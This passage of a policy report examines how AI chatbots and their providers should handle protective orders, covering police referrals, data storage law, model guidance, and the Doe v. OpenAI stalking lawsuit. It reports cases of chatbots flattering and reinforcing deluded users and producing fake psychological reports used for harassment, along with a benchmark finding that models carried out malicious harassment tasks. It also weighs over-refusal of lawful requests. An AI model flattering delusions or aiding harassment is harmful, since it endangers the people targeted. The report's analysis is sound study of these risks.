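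An arrest in Florida in the fall of 2026 shows what defenders of private chats might fear. According to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026), a woman allegedly told Claude she planned to "shoot up" a nearby sheriff's office. Anthropic's software flagged the chat, an employee read it, and the company informed the police. The sheriff said she had admitted using Claude like a diary. Prosecutors charged her with making a written threat, a serious felony. Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had not confirmed its part in the case. Florida's statute covers threats sent in a way that another person may view, so the company's monitoring may help make such a message a crime. A threat in a paper diary that nobody else can see would be much harder to prosecute.

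The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian civil liberties group, argues in its report on Bill C-34 (JCCF, 2026) that a company can't reliably find dangerous conversations without examining all of them, and that people who know this will avoid sensitive subjects. The group expects a broad chilling effect but doesn't measure it. The group also doesn't mention that an assistant has to process every message in order to reply. The greater loss of privacy comes when the company labels a message, stores the label and shows the conversation to an employee.

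Better evidence comes from older technology. Jonathon Penney found in *Chilling Effects* (2016) that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism fell suddenly after June 2013, when newspapers revealed how much internet traffic the US National Security Agency was collecting. Most of the readers who stayed away had presumably done nothing wrong. But it is easy to stop looking up articles, and a lonely person might keep confiding in an assistant despite the risk. A policy also can't deter people who have never heard of it, and the woman in Florida apparently did not know that anyone at Anthropic could read her chats.

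Carrie Lippy and colleagues, in *The Impact of Mandatory Reporting Laws on Survivors of Intimate Partner Violence* (2020), surveyed more than 2,000 people who had contacted a national domestic violence hotline in the United States. Over a third had not asked someone for help because that person might have been required to report the abuse. A chatbot differs from a nurse, and the survey covered victims rather than abusers, but the finding is good reason to think that reporting policies can drive away people they are meant to protect.

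Organizations that help victims already take confidentiality seriously. Those that receive federal money under the Violence Against Women Act generally can't disclose a client's identity without written consent unless a law or court requires it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Broad, Diverse Coalition Backs New People-First Model Chatbot Bill* (2026) lists some groups that work on sexual violence among more than 70 endorsers of a model law from the Center (EPIC) and two other groups. As EPIC (2026) summarizes it, the law would limit the use of chats to profile people. Endorsing it doesn't commit a victims' group to opposing police referrals, since a group can want a woman's escape plans kept private and still want a company to tell the police about a user who plans to follow her.

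The threat of a report might also deter the wrong people. A respondent who fears being reported can download a free model and run it on his own computer, where no company will see what he writes. The users who stay on monitored services would then tend to be less careful or less dangerous.

### What the provider would have to store

An assistant can take account of an order within a single conversation without the provider keeping a special record. But it can respect the order in a later conversation only if the provider has recorded that the order exists. Privacy advocates have a strong argument against keeping such a record, because it could harm both people named in the order.

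Memory features already store such facts, though not reliably. When OpenAI introduced memory in ChatGPT in 2024, the feature kept short notes about a user, such as a job or a child's name, which the user could read and delete. Deleting a conversation did not delete a note saved from it. OpenAI later let ChatGPT draw on past conversations more generally, and said it was steering ChatGPT away from remembering sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asked it to. That default is sensible for privacy, but it may also lead the assistant to forget a protective order, as the respondent would prefer.

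In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes this kind of record hard to justify. Article 9 prohibits processing data about health, sex life and several other sensitive subjects unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. It would cover a respondent's account of his depression after a divorce and a protected person's description of her injuries. Article 10 covers data about "criminal convictions and offences or related security measures". Even with a user's consent, a private company can process such data only under the control of an official authority, or where EU or national law authorizes it and provides appropriate safeguards.

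A no-contact order imposed as part of a criminal sentence almost certainly falls under Article 10 of the GDPR. A civil order is less clear, because no court has convicted anyone. But a note that the respondent broke the order would probably count as data about an offense in countries where the breach is a crime. The UK has its own version of the GDPR, and its Data Protection Act 2018 makes some allowance for preventing unlawful acts and safeguarding people at risk. A provider there might be able to justify a narrow record if it could show the record was necessary.

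The GDPR also gives people the right to ask a company what data it holds about them. Suppose a woman tells an assistant that her former husband is under an order and that she has moved to Leeds. The company now holds data about him, even if he has never used its service. If he asks for a copy, the company has to avoid revealing what she said. Article 15 lets it withhold material that would harm the rights of others, but an employee or software has to notice the danger first.

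A record of the order on the respondent's own account could also expose the person it protects. Protective orders often list the places he must avoid, such as her home, her workplace and the children's school. Federal law keeps such details off government websites, but a hacker who broke into the provider's database might get them all at once. Abusers often know or demand their partners' passwords, so he could learn about her application from a note in her own assistant's memory before he is served with the order.

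*The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* raises a similar concern about a US bill that would have companies keep teenagers' chats for parents to review. Such an archive would attract hackers, identity thieves and people looking for evidence in lawsuits. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) warns that adults' chats could also be sought as evidence. A stored label saying "subject to restraining order" could surface in a respondent's custody dispute years after the order expired or a judge threw it out.

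A provider could reduce these risks by storing only a flag and an expiry date, with no names or addresses. But the flag would be of little use, because an assistant with no other information about the order couldn't determine whether "Anna" in a draft email is the protected person or the user's accountant.

### When monitoring becomes a government search

In the United States, privacy advocates have a constitutional argument against laws that would require providers to monitor their users. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches by the government but does not restrict a private company acting for its own reasons, so OpenAI needs no warrant to scan its users' chats. Under *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), the police may also examine what a private party has already searched, as long as they do not go significantly beyond that search.

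The Fourth Amendment applies to a private company's search if the company acts as an instrument or agent of the government. Courts usually ask whether officials knew about the search and encouraged it, and whether the company was trying to help the police or had its own purposes. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the amendment to drug and alcohol tests that private railroads gave their workers. It included tests that federal rules permitted but did not require, because the government had removed legal obstacles to the testing, made clear that it preferred testing and claimed a right to the results.

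In its law on child sexual abuse images, Congress has tried to keep private scanning separate from government searches. Providers must report such images when they become aware of them, but the statute expressly does not require them to search. Courts have generally treated companies that scan voluntarily as private parties. A law that ordered AI companies to scan every chat for threats, or for breaches of protective orders, would end that separation. A duty to report only what a company had found through its own monitoring would be easier to defend.

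Even then, a court would have to decide whether users can reasonably expect privacy in their chats. The Supreme Court has traditionally held that people lose this expectation for information they give a company, but it declined to extend the rule to detailed phone-location records in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). A federal appeals court has protected the contents of emails. Chats are as revealing as emails, although the company participates in a chat and only carries an email.

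Compulsory scanning could hurt protected persons by weakening a prosecution. If a judge ruled that the scan was an unconstitutional search, the respondent could ask the court to exclude his own messages from the trial. The judge might still admit them if the police had reasonably relied on the law requiring the scan.

JCCF makes an argument under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms that is comparable to the Fourth Amendment argument in the United States. Canada's Supreme Court held in *R. v. Marakah* (2017) that people can have a reasonable expectation of privacy in text messages they have sent. If companies pass chats to the police, officers may get material they would otherwise need a judge's permission to obtain. This objection is weaker against Bill C-34 than it would be against a reporting mandate, because the bill would let companies choose to report nobody.

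### A stated plan against a named person

The case for keeping chats private is weakest when a user describes a plan to hurt a specific person. Darren Zhou, the Florida man whom OpenAI reported to the FBI, had written out a plan to kill his ex-girlfriend. Leaving the matter to the courts would have achieved little, because the police did not know about the plan. The argument that police and judges have better evidence than a company also fails here, because OpenAI had the evidence and the police could investigate it once they were told.

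Some of what Zhou wrote may have been untrue. According to 박 (2026), in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*, he told ChatGPT that he had bought a rifle, a handgun and a shotgun, but his lawyer later said that he owned no guns. The stalking was real, but officers confirmed it by visiting the woman, and a company could not have confirmed it by reading his chats more carefully.

The Brazilian farmer's case is less clear. According to InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина*, the police believed that he planned to kill his son before June 20 and arrested him on June 19. They found a noose and four bottles of unidentified substances. A police official said that everything OpenAI had reported proved true, but a noose is better evidence of suicidal thoughts than of a plan to kill his son. Prosecutors had not charged him by mid-September. Even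 so, few people would have wanted OpenAI to wait until after June 20 to see whether he would act.

Dominican Republic Post's *The chatbot murder guide* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera article, describes a case in which Anthropic reported a San Francisco user who had allegedly claimed to own an AR-15 rifle and to have its chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". The man said he was joking, and the police neither detained nor charged him. The threshold for reporting should depend partly on how often such mistakes happen, but a police visit is a modest harm compared with ignoring a threat to shoot a named person.

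Most critics of reporting seem to accept some exception for cases like these. Geist concedes that, in hindsight, reporting the Tumbler Ridge shooter would have done more good than banning her account. He objects to lowering OpenAI's threshold for reporting but doesn't propose another. Techdirt accepts that a referral can sometimes help but doesn't say when. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, a Canadian research group that favors regulating chatbots, argues that monitoring and reporting private conversations cannot be the whole answer and would rather change how companies design their products. JCCF wants Parliament to reject Bill C-34 and enforce existing criminal law, and its recommendations include no exception for stated threats.

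US law draws a more precise line. The Stored Communications Act limits what some online services may reveal about their customers' messages, but it lets them give the contents to the government if they believe in good faith that an emergency involving "danger of death or serious physical injury" requires disclosure without delay. Lawyers disagree about whether the act covers chatbots, but its emergency standard fits what most of these critics seem willing to accept. The standard would allow a report about Zhou but not one about a respondent who wants help with a birthday message, and probably not one about the man who leaves flowers on his ex-wife's porch.

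Accepting the exception creates a problem for anyone who also objects to surveillance, because OpenAI found Zhou's messages with software that scans other people's too. Jenin Younes, a civil liberties lawyer quoted in Dominican Republic Post, thinks that forcing companies to build a surveillance system is "probably a bridge too far", particularly where they don't already screen chats, but finds the risk of mass killings hard to dismiss. A company that already screens chats knows about some threats, so its silence is harder to excuse. Even without screening, a company could act on a notice of abuse. When Jane Doe wrote to OpenAI about her former boyfriend, its staff could have checked his account without scanning anyone else's.

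## The case for changing what the assistant says and does

An assistant can take account of a protective order without anyone else learning about it. On this view, when a user mentions an order, the assistant should factor it into its answers, much as it would factor in a peanut allergy when suggesting dinner. It should decline to help breach the order but help with everything the order allows, and it should not report anyone.

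The main advantage of this approach is that mistakes do little harm. If an assistant declines to draft an email because of an order that expired last year, the user can explain the mistake or write the email himself, whereas a company that calls the police over the same order may send officers to an innocent man's door. The assistant also only has to work out what the order forbids, which is usually easier than deciding whether the user is dangerous.

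### Brett Dadig

Brett Dadig, whose indictment came up earlier, is probably the best-documented case of a man who used a chatbot while under protective orders. Dadig, 31, of Whitehall, near Pittsburgh, considered himself a social media influencer, and much of his podcast was about wanting to find a wife. According to *Whitehall Borough Resident Charged with Cyberstalking, Interstate Stalking and Threats* (2025), from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Pennsylvania, he harassed 11 women from Pennsylvania, Ohio, Florida, Iowa and New York. He turned up uninvited at their homes and workplaces, followed them, tried to get them fired, and posted their pictures, names and locations online. He talked about breaking their jaws and fingers. When gyms banned him or someone reported him to the police in one city, he moved on to another.

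Two of the Pittsburgh women obtained protection from abuse orders, and Dadig violated both online and in person. One of them, who worked at a Pilates studio, got an emergency order on August 16, 2025, after he repeatedly called the studio and posted about her, Ward reported in *Indictment says accused cyberstalker blames ChatGPT for condoning behavior*. He kept talking about her on his podcast and contacting the studio, and police arrested him twice for violating the order. Court Watch, a news site that covers court filings, reports that she moved out of her home and worked fewer hours because she was afraid he would appear. In Iowa, according to the indictment, he followed another woman to her car in a parking garage, put his hands around her neck and groped her.

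Prosecutors first charged Dadig on November 7, 2025, and a grand jury indicted him on 14 counts in early December. *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking, Interstate Stalking* (2026), from the same office, reports that he entered his plea on March 19, 2026. Each charge that involved a breached order carried at least 12 months in prison. The sentencing guidelines range was 41 to 51 months, according to TribLive, a Pittsburgh news site. His lawyer told the court that Dadig had bipolar disorder, had become manic in 2025 after a long depression, and had been in the hospital three times that fall. In October 2026, a judge sentenced him to nearly four years and called his behavior "profound, outrageous, and inexcusable", according to WPXI's *Convicted cyberstalker sentenced to years in prison for harassing women online* (2026).

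The guilty plea establishes that Dadig stalked these women, but not what ChatGPT told him, because prosecutors did not have to prove anything about a chatbot to convict him. Their claims about the chatbot are brief. When they announced the indictment, they said he had relied on a chatbot's advice in trying to meet women at gyms, and had harassed the women "thereafter". When they announced the plea, they went slightly further and said the indictment detailed how he relied on such advice while stalking.

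The more alarming material comes largely from Dadig himself. He said on his podcast that ChatGPT was his "therapist" and "best friend". He claimed it told him that God's plan was for him to build a platform, that his "haters" were sharpening him, and that he should keep messaging women. The indictment also describes replies to his questions about a future wife, including a suggestion that he might meet her at a boutique gym. It says he "viewed" ChatGPT's responses as encouragement to continue, which is a claim about how he interpreted them. Dadig had reason to make the chatbot sound admiring, and his lawyer says he was manic at the time.

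The published accounts also don't make clear whether Dadig told ChatGPT about the gym bans or the orders. Telling a single man that he may meet someone at a gym is usually harmless, but it is reckless if gyms keep banning him for harassing women. A rule about disclosed orders would have applied only if he had mentioned them, though a model better at recognizing mania might have replied differently even if he hadn't. OpenAI expanded its guidance on mania and delusions on October 27, 2025, in the last weeks of Dadig's stalking. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) say its models should acknowledge a user's feelings without reinforcing beliefs that have no basis. But Dadig continued after two arrests, so a less flattering chatbot probably wouldn't have stopped him.

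### What a respondent might ask

Most respondents' requests will be more ordinary than Dadig's. In the examples below, the user has told the assistant that he is under a final order with a no-contact term.

If he uploads the order and asks what it means, the assistant should explain it fully, including the dates, the distance he must keep, the people he can't contact and any exceptions. It should also mention consequences he may not expect. For example, federal law bars many respondents under final orders from having guns, even if the order doesn't mention guns. If a term is ambiguous, the assistant should tell him so, suggest that he ask a lawyer or the court's self-help center, and advise him to follow the stricter reading until he has an answer. Some respondents break orders because they misunderstand them, so an assistant that refuses to discuss the order may make the protected person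 less safe.

He may also want to prepare for a hearing, perhaps because the protected person has asked the court to extend the order. He has a right to oppose the extension, and a judge can decide more easily with a clear account from each side. The assistant can help him write a timeline, sort his text messages and practice answering difficult questions. It should warn him that what he says in court could be used in a criminal case, which is a good reason to see a lawyer first. It should not help him invent events or pressure the protected person to withdraw. It should also be wary of writing a professional-looking assessment of her mental health, since a respondent could easily describe one as evidence for his hearing. Jane Doe's former boyfriend allegedly used ChatGPT to produce such documents.

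A request for help with an apology to the protected person is harder because an apology sounds kind. Under a no-contact term, it is bad advice to get in touch and make amends, but an assistant trained on large amounts of human writing will tend to suggest it because almost anyone would, and it is usually good advice. Sending the letter may be a crime however sincere it is, and the protected person who opens it learns that the sender is still thinking about them and is willing to ignore a judge. They may also worry about what the sender will do if they don't reply. Even Alcoholics Anonymous, which asks its members to make direct amends to people they have harmed, makes an exception when this would injure someone.

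The assistant should therefore tell him that the order bars the letter, decline to write it, and ask what he hoped it would achieve. If he wants to take responsibility, he can start with a counselor or a program for people who have abused their partners, and if he wants to be in touch again, he can ask the judge to change the order. A letter he promises never to send is harder to judge. Writing one helps some people deal with guilt, but a polished letter addressed to her is easy to send on impulse. It would be safer to help him write privately about what he did, without addressing it to her.

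Some respondents will try to get around the order without realizing it. A man might ask for help with a text to a mutual friend: "Could you let Anna know I'm in therapy now?" This is indirect contact, and the assistant should decline to write it and explain that the friend could get into trouble too. But if he wants to invite the same friend to go fishing, the assistant should help, because he is still allowed to have friends. If Anna needs to know something, such as the deadline for them both to sign a lease, his lawyer can usually tell hers.

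The assistant should refuse to find the protected person's new address, or to work it out from her photos, her habits or her friends' posts, even when the user gives a respectable reason. A respondent who needs to have court papers delivered can ask the court how to serve them at a confidential address, and many states give victims a substitute address for legal documents. A harder case is a respondent who wants to know which street to avoid, since he could walk past her new home by accident. A judge can weigh that risk against the danger of telling him where she lives, but an assistant can't. In the meantime, he can leave if he sees her.

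Arranging a handover of the children is different because many orders make an exception for it. The assistant should ask what the exception says and help the respondent stay within it. "I'll be at the library at five on Saturday with Maya's coat" is a good message. "Maya cries every night because we're not a family anymore" is an appeal to the protected person, even in the same text. If the order requires a particular app or a supervised meeting place, the reply should follow that too. The assistant may not have seen the order, and the respondent may be lying about the exception, but a short message about a coat does limited harm if he is. If the assistant refused every such request, some children would be left waiting for a parent who was allowed to come.

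### What a protected person might ask

A protected person often needs more practical help than a respondent does, and the assistant should not become guarded when she writes "restraining order" or "he's outside again".

A user protected by an order often needs a record of breaches. The assistant can set up a log with the date, time and place of each incident, what the respondent did, who saw it, and the number of any police report. It should suggest that she keep the original messages, since a screenshot may cut off the phone number or date. It should also leave her wording mostly alone. If she writes "he drove past slowly" and the assistant changes this to "he menaced me from his vehicle", the respondent's lawyer could use the exaggeration to challenge her account. She should keep the log somewhere he can't open, which rules out an account whose password he knows.

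Safety planning needs more care because generic advice can be dangerous. The assistant should first find out whether she is in danger now and whether he might be able to see her device. If she is in danger, she should call the emergency number. Otherwise, the assistant can help her think through her journey to work, who collects the children, which neighbors should know about the order, and which accounts the two of them still share. A victims' advocate can go through the plan with her and often knows the local police and shelters. If she finds a tracker on her car, removing it immediately could alert the respondent and damage evidence, so she may want to speak to an advocate or the police first.

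A user who asks where "he" lives now may be the protected person or the respondent. The assistant can ask which, but users can lie, so a reply that is safe in either case is better. If the user wants papers served, the assistant can explain how to arrange this through the sheriff or a process server. That gives a protected person what she needs without giving an address to a respondent posing as one.

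### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document about how their models should behave. Both documents already support much of this view, although neither company wrote its document mainly with protective orders in mind.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) tells models not to facilitate illegal behavior. If a user says he intends to break the law, a model should normally refuse even help it would give anyone else. So when a respondent writes "I know there's an order, but I'm emailing her anyway," a routine writing task becomes one the model should decline. The case is harder if he mentions the order on Monday and asks for a birthday message on Tuesday, because he hasn't said he means to break the law and the model has to connect the two facts itself.

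OpenAI also tells its models not to give out private information about people, even if it is available online. *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists preventing serious harm to "users or others" among the company's three goals, so the protected person's interests matter even though she isn't the customer. If someone seems to be in imminent danger, the model should offer safety information and encourage the user to get help, but it should not contact the authorities on its own initiative. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, but the main changes it listed concern teenagers, false premises and how models describe their own abilities, so these rules probably still apply.

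Anthropic relies more on the model's judgment. *Claude's constitution*, which the company published in January 2026, asks Claude to weigh how likely and how severe a harm is, whether the people affected have consented, and how much difference its help would make. Privacy and freedom from undue surveillance are among the values Claude should consider. In an example very close to this report's subject, Claude can tell someone how to whittle a knife, but it shouldn't tell someone who wants the knife to kill a sister. It may also stay wary for the rest of the conversation, even if the user says it was a joke.

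The constitution also suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the reply that would be best as a policy. This works quite well for protective orders. If a thousand respondents asked what "indirect contact" means, nearly all would want to know what they may do, and the rest would learn nothing useful for stalking. Most respondents who disclose a no-contact term and then ask for a warm message to the person it protects would break the order by sending it, and those with an exception can say so.

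Anthropic asks Claude to basically rule out reporting people's wrongdoing to outsiders without authorization. The police reports described earlier, about a woman in Florida and a man in San Francisco, came from the company, not the assistant. If a respondent asks whether what he types will stay private, the assistant can truthfully say that it won't call anyone, but it should not promise that nobody will read the conversation, because people at the company might.

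### How well models do this

A published rule only describes what a company wants. Anthropic concedes that training is difficult and that Claude might not always live up to the constitution.

OpenAI has begun measuring the gap for its own models. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests for how well models follow the *Model Spec*. Because the *Model Spec* covers everything from conflicting instructions to writing style, a model could write the apology and still get a good overall score, so that score would be weak evidence of how the model handles stalking.

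In December 2025, the news site Futurism gave xAI's Grok the names of 33 people who were not public figures and asked for their addresses. Ten replies contained a correct, current home address, seven contained an old one, and four gave a workplace. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined similar requests, but a respondent they refused could have tried Grok instead. The test was small and xAI may have changed Grok since, but it is good evidence that models can differ greatly on the request that is probably most dangerous to a protected person.

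The users in Futurism's reporting hadn't disclosed an order, and no published test seems to measure what happens when someone does. Such a test would not be hard to design. Researchers could send the same request with and without the order, disclose the order 30 messages before the request, and switch the user from respondent to protected person. They could add an exception for the children to the order in half the cases. They would need to count both help with a breach and refusal of lawful requests, because an assistant that refused to talk to anyone who mentioned a court would get a perfect score if only the first were counted.

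Such a test should also use long conversations, because a model that at first declines to help with the apology may give in after the user has spent an hour saying how sorry they are. Experiments on flattering replies suggest this worry is reasonable.

### When the assistant can send and search

When an assistant only writes text, a respondent still has to copy the message and send it, which gives him a moment to reconsider. An assistant with access to his email can contact the protected person itself, and neither he nor the assistant can undo that contact.

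OpenAI added rules for this kind of work to the *Model Spec* in September 2025. Under these rules, an assistant should act only within limits the user has agreed to, prefer actions it can undo, and minimize and disclose any it can't. The rules are mainly meant to protect the user from unwanted side effects. They would also help protect a person covered by a protective order if the assistant treated a message to that person as a serious side effect and checked before sending it.

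A respondent could breach an order without meaning to. He might ask the assistant to invite everyone from last year's party, answer all his unread email, or share the holiday photos with the family group, and the protected person could be among the recipients. A court may decide that he didn't knowingly violate the order, but she will still have received his message. An assistant that knows about the order could leave her out and tell him why. It could also offer to block her address and number on his accounts, which would make it more useful to a careful respondent than one that ignored the order.

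A series of harmless searches can add up to tracking someone. A user might ask which gyms are near a certain office, then which of them offer a Tuesday class, and then who appears in a gym's photos. An assistant that handles the whole series has more evidence of the user's purpose than a search engine that receives one query at a time. It should stop when the purpose becomes clear, even if each remaining step would be fine alone.

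Some evidence suggests that giving models tools doesn't make them more careful. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 110 malicious tasks that required tools such as email and web search, with harassment among the 11 categories. Several leading models of the time carried out many of these tasks without the user having to trick them. Newer models have since replaced all of those models. The tasks were also openly malicious, so even a model that refused every one might still send a respondent's party invitation, which doesn't look malicious.

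The side effects of an assistant's actions could also harm protected persons. If a woman asks for help documenting what her former husband posts about her, an assistant using her account might alert him by viewing his profile, or accidentally accept his old friend request. She would probably prefer that it work only from screenshots she has saved.

An assistant with memory can apply an order in a later conversation, such as when a man mentions it in March and asks for a message to Anna in September. (The risks of storing the order are a separate matter.) Because the order may have ended by then, the assistant should ask, "You mentioned an order about Anna in the spring. Is it still in force?" If he says it has ended, the assistant can't prove otherwise, but he has at least had to think about it. The assistant should raise the order only when a request involves it. A respondent who wants a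 recipe doesn't need a reminder, which could also reveal the order to someone else looking at the screen.

### Users who hide the order

One objection is that users will learn to hide protective orders from the assistant. A respondent who wants help with a letter to the protected person can leave out the order, claim that a judge lifted it, or call the person his cousin, and the assistant will probably write the letter.

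This objection is largely correct about determined stalkers, and it limits what to expect from this approach. The approach will tend to stop people most easily when they are confused, impulsive or willing to be talked out of breaking the order, and they are probably less dangerous than the people who lie. But confused and impulsive people also break orders, and their messages can be frightening. A man who doesn't know that a birthday card counts as contact has no reason to hide the order, and he may be glad to find out before he posts the card.

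A user who hides the order also can't get help understanding its terms or preparing for a hearing. He can mention it to get that help and then ask for the letter in a new conversation, but by then he knows that the letter is forbidden. An assistant should refuse some of the most dangerous requests, such as tracking down a private person who doesn't want to be found, even if no court has been involved.

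### Respondents who mean no harm

The opposite objection is that this approach treats people as suspects. Some respondents are under orders that a judge should have refused, and many others have no intention of going near the protected person. A man in that position may have lost his home and most of his time with his children. If the assistant lectures him about domestic violence, he will reasonably feel insulted, and he may stop asking the questions that would keep him out of trouble.

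Much depends on how the assistant declines. If it tells a respondent "I can't help you harass someone," it accuses him of something he may not have done. It could instead say, "The order bars messages to her, even friendly ones, so sending this could get you arrested." That explanation doesn't judge his character, and it is true even if the order was a mistake. In 2025, OpenAI changed its recommended style of refusal to what it calls safe completion, in which the model gives as much help as it safely can instead of turning the user away. Here, that could mean declining to help with the message and offering to help him ask the judge for permission to send one.

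Even a tactful assistant will sometimes refuse to help with a lawful message because the user forgot to mention an exception or didn't know there was one. He loses a few minutes and may get angry. If the assistant instead helps with a message that the order prohibits, the protected person receives contact that a court had forbidden. It seems reasonable to accept a fair number of mistaken refusals to prevent one such message, as long as the assistant listens when the user corrects it.

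## The case for restricting the user's account

An assistant has only the information its user gives it, and a stalker has good reason to leave things out. The company behind the assistant may know more if the victim has written to it, a court has sent it papers, or its own software has flagged the account. On this view, a company that gets specific notice should investigate and, if the report holds up, cut the user off.

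The main test so far of the idea that companies should restrict a user's account is the lawsuit *Doe v. OpenAI*. The plaintiff says the company had several chances to stop her former boyfriend from using ChatGPT to harass her.

### Jane Doe's account

Doe concedes in a footnote to her *Complaint* (2026) that she has no direct access to the man's chats. She relies on documents he generated with ChatGPT and sent to her, his descriptions of his conversations, emails between him and OpenAI that he copied to her, and the changes she saw in him. The emails and documents are good evidence of what OpenAI wrote to him and what ChatGPT produced, but without his prompts it is hard to tell how far he steered the output. No court has tested her allegations at trial.

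The man is a 53-year-old Silicon Valley entrepreneur who became convinced that he had invented a cure for sleep apnea. Doe alleges that GPT-4o, the model he was using, told him that powerful forces were watching him and treated helicopters near his home as evidence of surveillance. The exhibits to her sworn statement, *Declaration of Jane Doe* (2026), show that she tried to use his trust in ChatGPT to help him. In July 2025 she sent him a prompt asking for a frank analysis of his mental state, and suggested he paste it into ChatGPT with one of his emails. He replied that ChatGPT now scored him as a "level 10 in sanity". He wrote that it had once told him he was "metabolically broken", but that "thousands of hours" of input had changed its assessment.

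According to the complaint, he also had ChatGPT write psychological reports on Doe, which described her as manipulative and abusive. One gave him a "Final Integrity Score" of 96% and her 26%. Another was supposedly written in a citation style that does not exist, described as part "Clinical APA". He sent the reports to her clients, among others. A client might easily dismiss a rambling email from an angry former boyfriend, but may wonder whether a professional wrote a document with headings and scores.

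On August 28, 2025, OpenAI closed the man's account for activity it labeled "Mass Casualty Weapons". He appealed, and OpenAI upheld the ban the same day and said it would consider no further appeals. The next day it restored his access and apologized, saying it had closed the account incorrectly. Doe alleges that a member of the safety team decided to restore the account after reviewing it, even though it was full of warning signs, including conversations titled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation".

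The second title may have an innocent explanation. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Should Court Order OpenAI to Cut off ChatGPT Access by Mentally Ill* (2026), the law professor Eugene Volokh guesses that it refers to the man's theory that sleep apnea in pregnant women suffocates fetuses. The exhibits support this guess, since the man's files include one called "Fetal Asphyxiation from Maternal Sleep Apnea". If OpenAI's software wrongly flagged this theory as a plan to kill people, the reviewer was right to reverse the ban on that ground. The title about a violence list is harder to explain innocently. But Doe's evidence for both titles is a screenshot the man sent her around September 25, almost a month after the review, so the reviewer may not have had either conversation to read.

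Her evidence about the following days is stronger because it doesn't depend on the chats. The man's account had been restored without his paid subscription, so he complained by email to OpenAI's trust and safety team. His email linked to one of the reports, which included Doe's full name. A support employee replied with advice about logging in. The man then wrote that the matter was "life or death" and that he was writing 215 scientific papers so fast that he had no time to read them. Anyone who opened the link and read both emails should have suspected that an unwell man was using ChatGPT to attack a real woman.

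Doe sent OpenAI her notice of abuse on November 13, 2025. She asked it to ban the man and preserve his data, gave it his email address, and described the reports. She copied an FBI employee and a San Francisco police officer. OpenAI replied that it was reviewing her report but, for privacy reasons, could not discuss action against a particular user. Material the man sent her afterward convinced her that he still had access.

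The harassment became more threatening. On December 31 he left a voicemail suggesting that she might go to prison or lose the use of her legs. The same day, Doe alleges, he used ChatGPT to convert a message about her disappearance into Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and numbers, then sent it to her and her family and told them to have an AI decode it. On January 6 he texted her, "Who is going to kill you?" Police arrested him later that month, and prosecutors charged him with four felonies, including communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him incompetent to stand trial and committed him to a mental health facility, but the state took too long to move him there from jail. On April 8, 2026, a judge ordered his release.

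Doe's lawyers contacted OpenAI that day and sued on April 9. One of the lawyers later said the man had threatened Doe again since his release, Harrison Dupré reported in *Woman Sues OpenAI, Saying ChatGPT Unleashed a Vicious Stalker Against Her*.

OpenAI probably did not know about a protective order during any of this. Doe's notice in November does not mention one. Her court papers, the earliest of which is the complaint, say that she obtained an emergency protective order but do not give its date. Her lawyers may have mentioned the order when they wrote to OpenAI the day before the complaint. Emergency orders last only days, so hers may have expired by then, and her lawyers wrote that she was trying to get another. The case is therefore better evidence of how OpenAI handles a report of stalking than of how it would respond to a court order.

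### Negligent entrustment

Of Doe's six legal claims, negligent entrustment bears most directly on the man's account. It makes people liable for supplying something to a person they know, or should know, is likely to use it dangerously. The usual example is lending a car to a drunk friend. Doe argues that OpenAI did the equivalent when it restored the man's account in August and again when it left the account open after her notice.

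The plaintiff must first show that OpenAI owed her a duty of care. People generally have no duty to stop someone else from committing a crime. But her lawyers rely on a California rule that people must not expose others to an unreasonable risk from a third person's foreseeable conduct. They argue that OpenAI was not a bystander because it created the risk by supplying the tool.

OpenAI must also have supplied the thing and been able to withhold it. It plainly controls who has an account, but the traditional rule, stated in section 390 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, covers a "chattel", meaning a movable object such as a car or a gun. A court would have to extend the rule to an online service. A reasonable argument for doing so is that a company providing a daily service can reconsider each day whether to continue, whereas someone who has lent a car may not be able to get it back.

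To show what OpenAI knew, Doe cites the weapons flag, the man's emails to the company and her own notice. The flag is the weakest evidence, since it concerned a different danger and may have been a mistake. Her notice is the strongest. In a lawsuit over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is harder to make in Doe's case, because she had written to the company and named the man.

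The harm must also have been foreseeable. After the notice, OpenAI could easily have foreseen that he would produce more reports about Doe, but it had less reason to expect bomb threats. The Restatement's rule covers only physical harm, while the injuries Doe lists are mainly emotional distress and damage to her reputation and career. A judge who applied the rule strictly could reject this claim and still let her ordinary negligence claim continue.

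Finally, ChatGPT must have been a substantial factor in causing her injuries. This is plausible for the reports, although he had already sent her some before the August ban. It is much less plausible for the voicemails and the text, which required only a phone. Free websites can also encode a message in Base64. Closing the account on November 14 would probably have prevented some of the harassment, but not the most frightening parts.

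### What the court ordered

In *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for (1) a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026), Doe's lawyers asked the court for immediate orders against OpenAI before trial. OpenAI's lawyers offered some of what she wanted before the hearing, and Judge Harold Kahn ruled on April 13.

| Doe's request | OpenAI's offer | Reported order |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off the man's access to all OpenAI products | Suspend his accounts, pending a full review | Keep the accounts suspended until May 6 |
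| Make sure he has no new accounts | Take some steps to prevent new ones | None |
| Tell Doe if he tries to use ChatGPT | No commitment | None |
| Warn the police and other possible victims of any threat | No commitment | None |
| Preserve his chats and give Doe copies | No commitment to give her copies | Give copies to her lawyers by April 17 |

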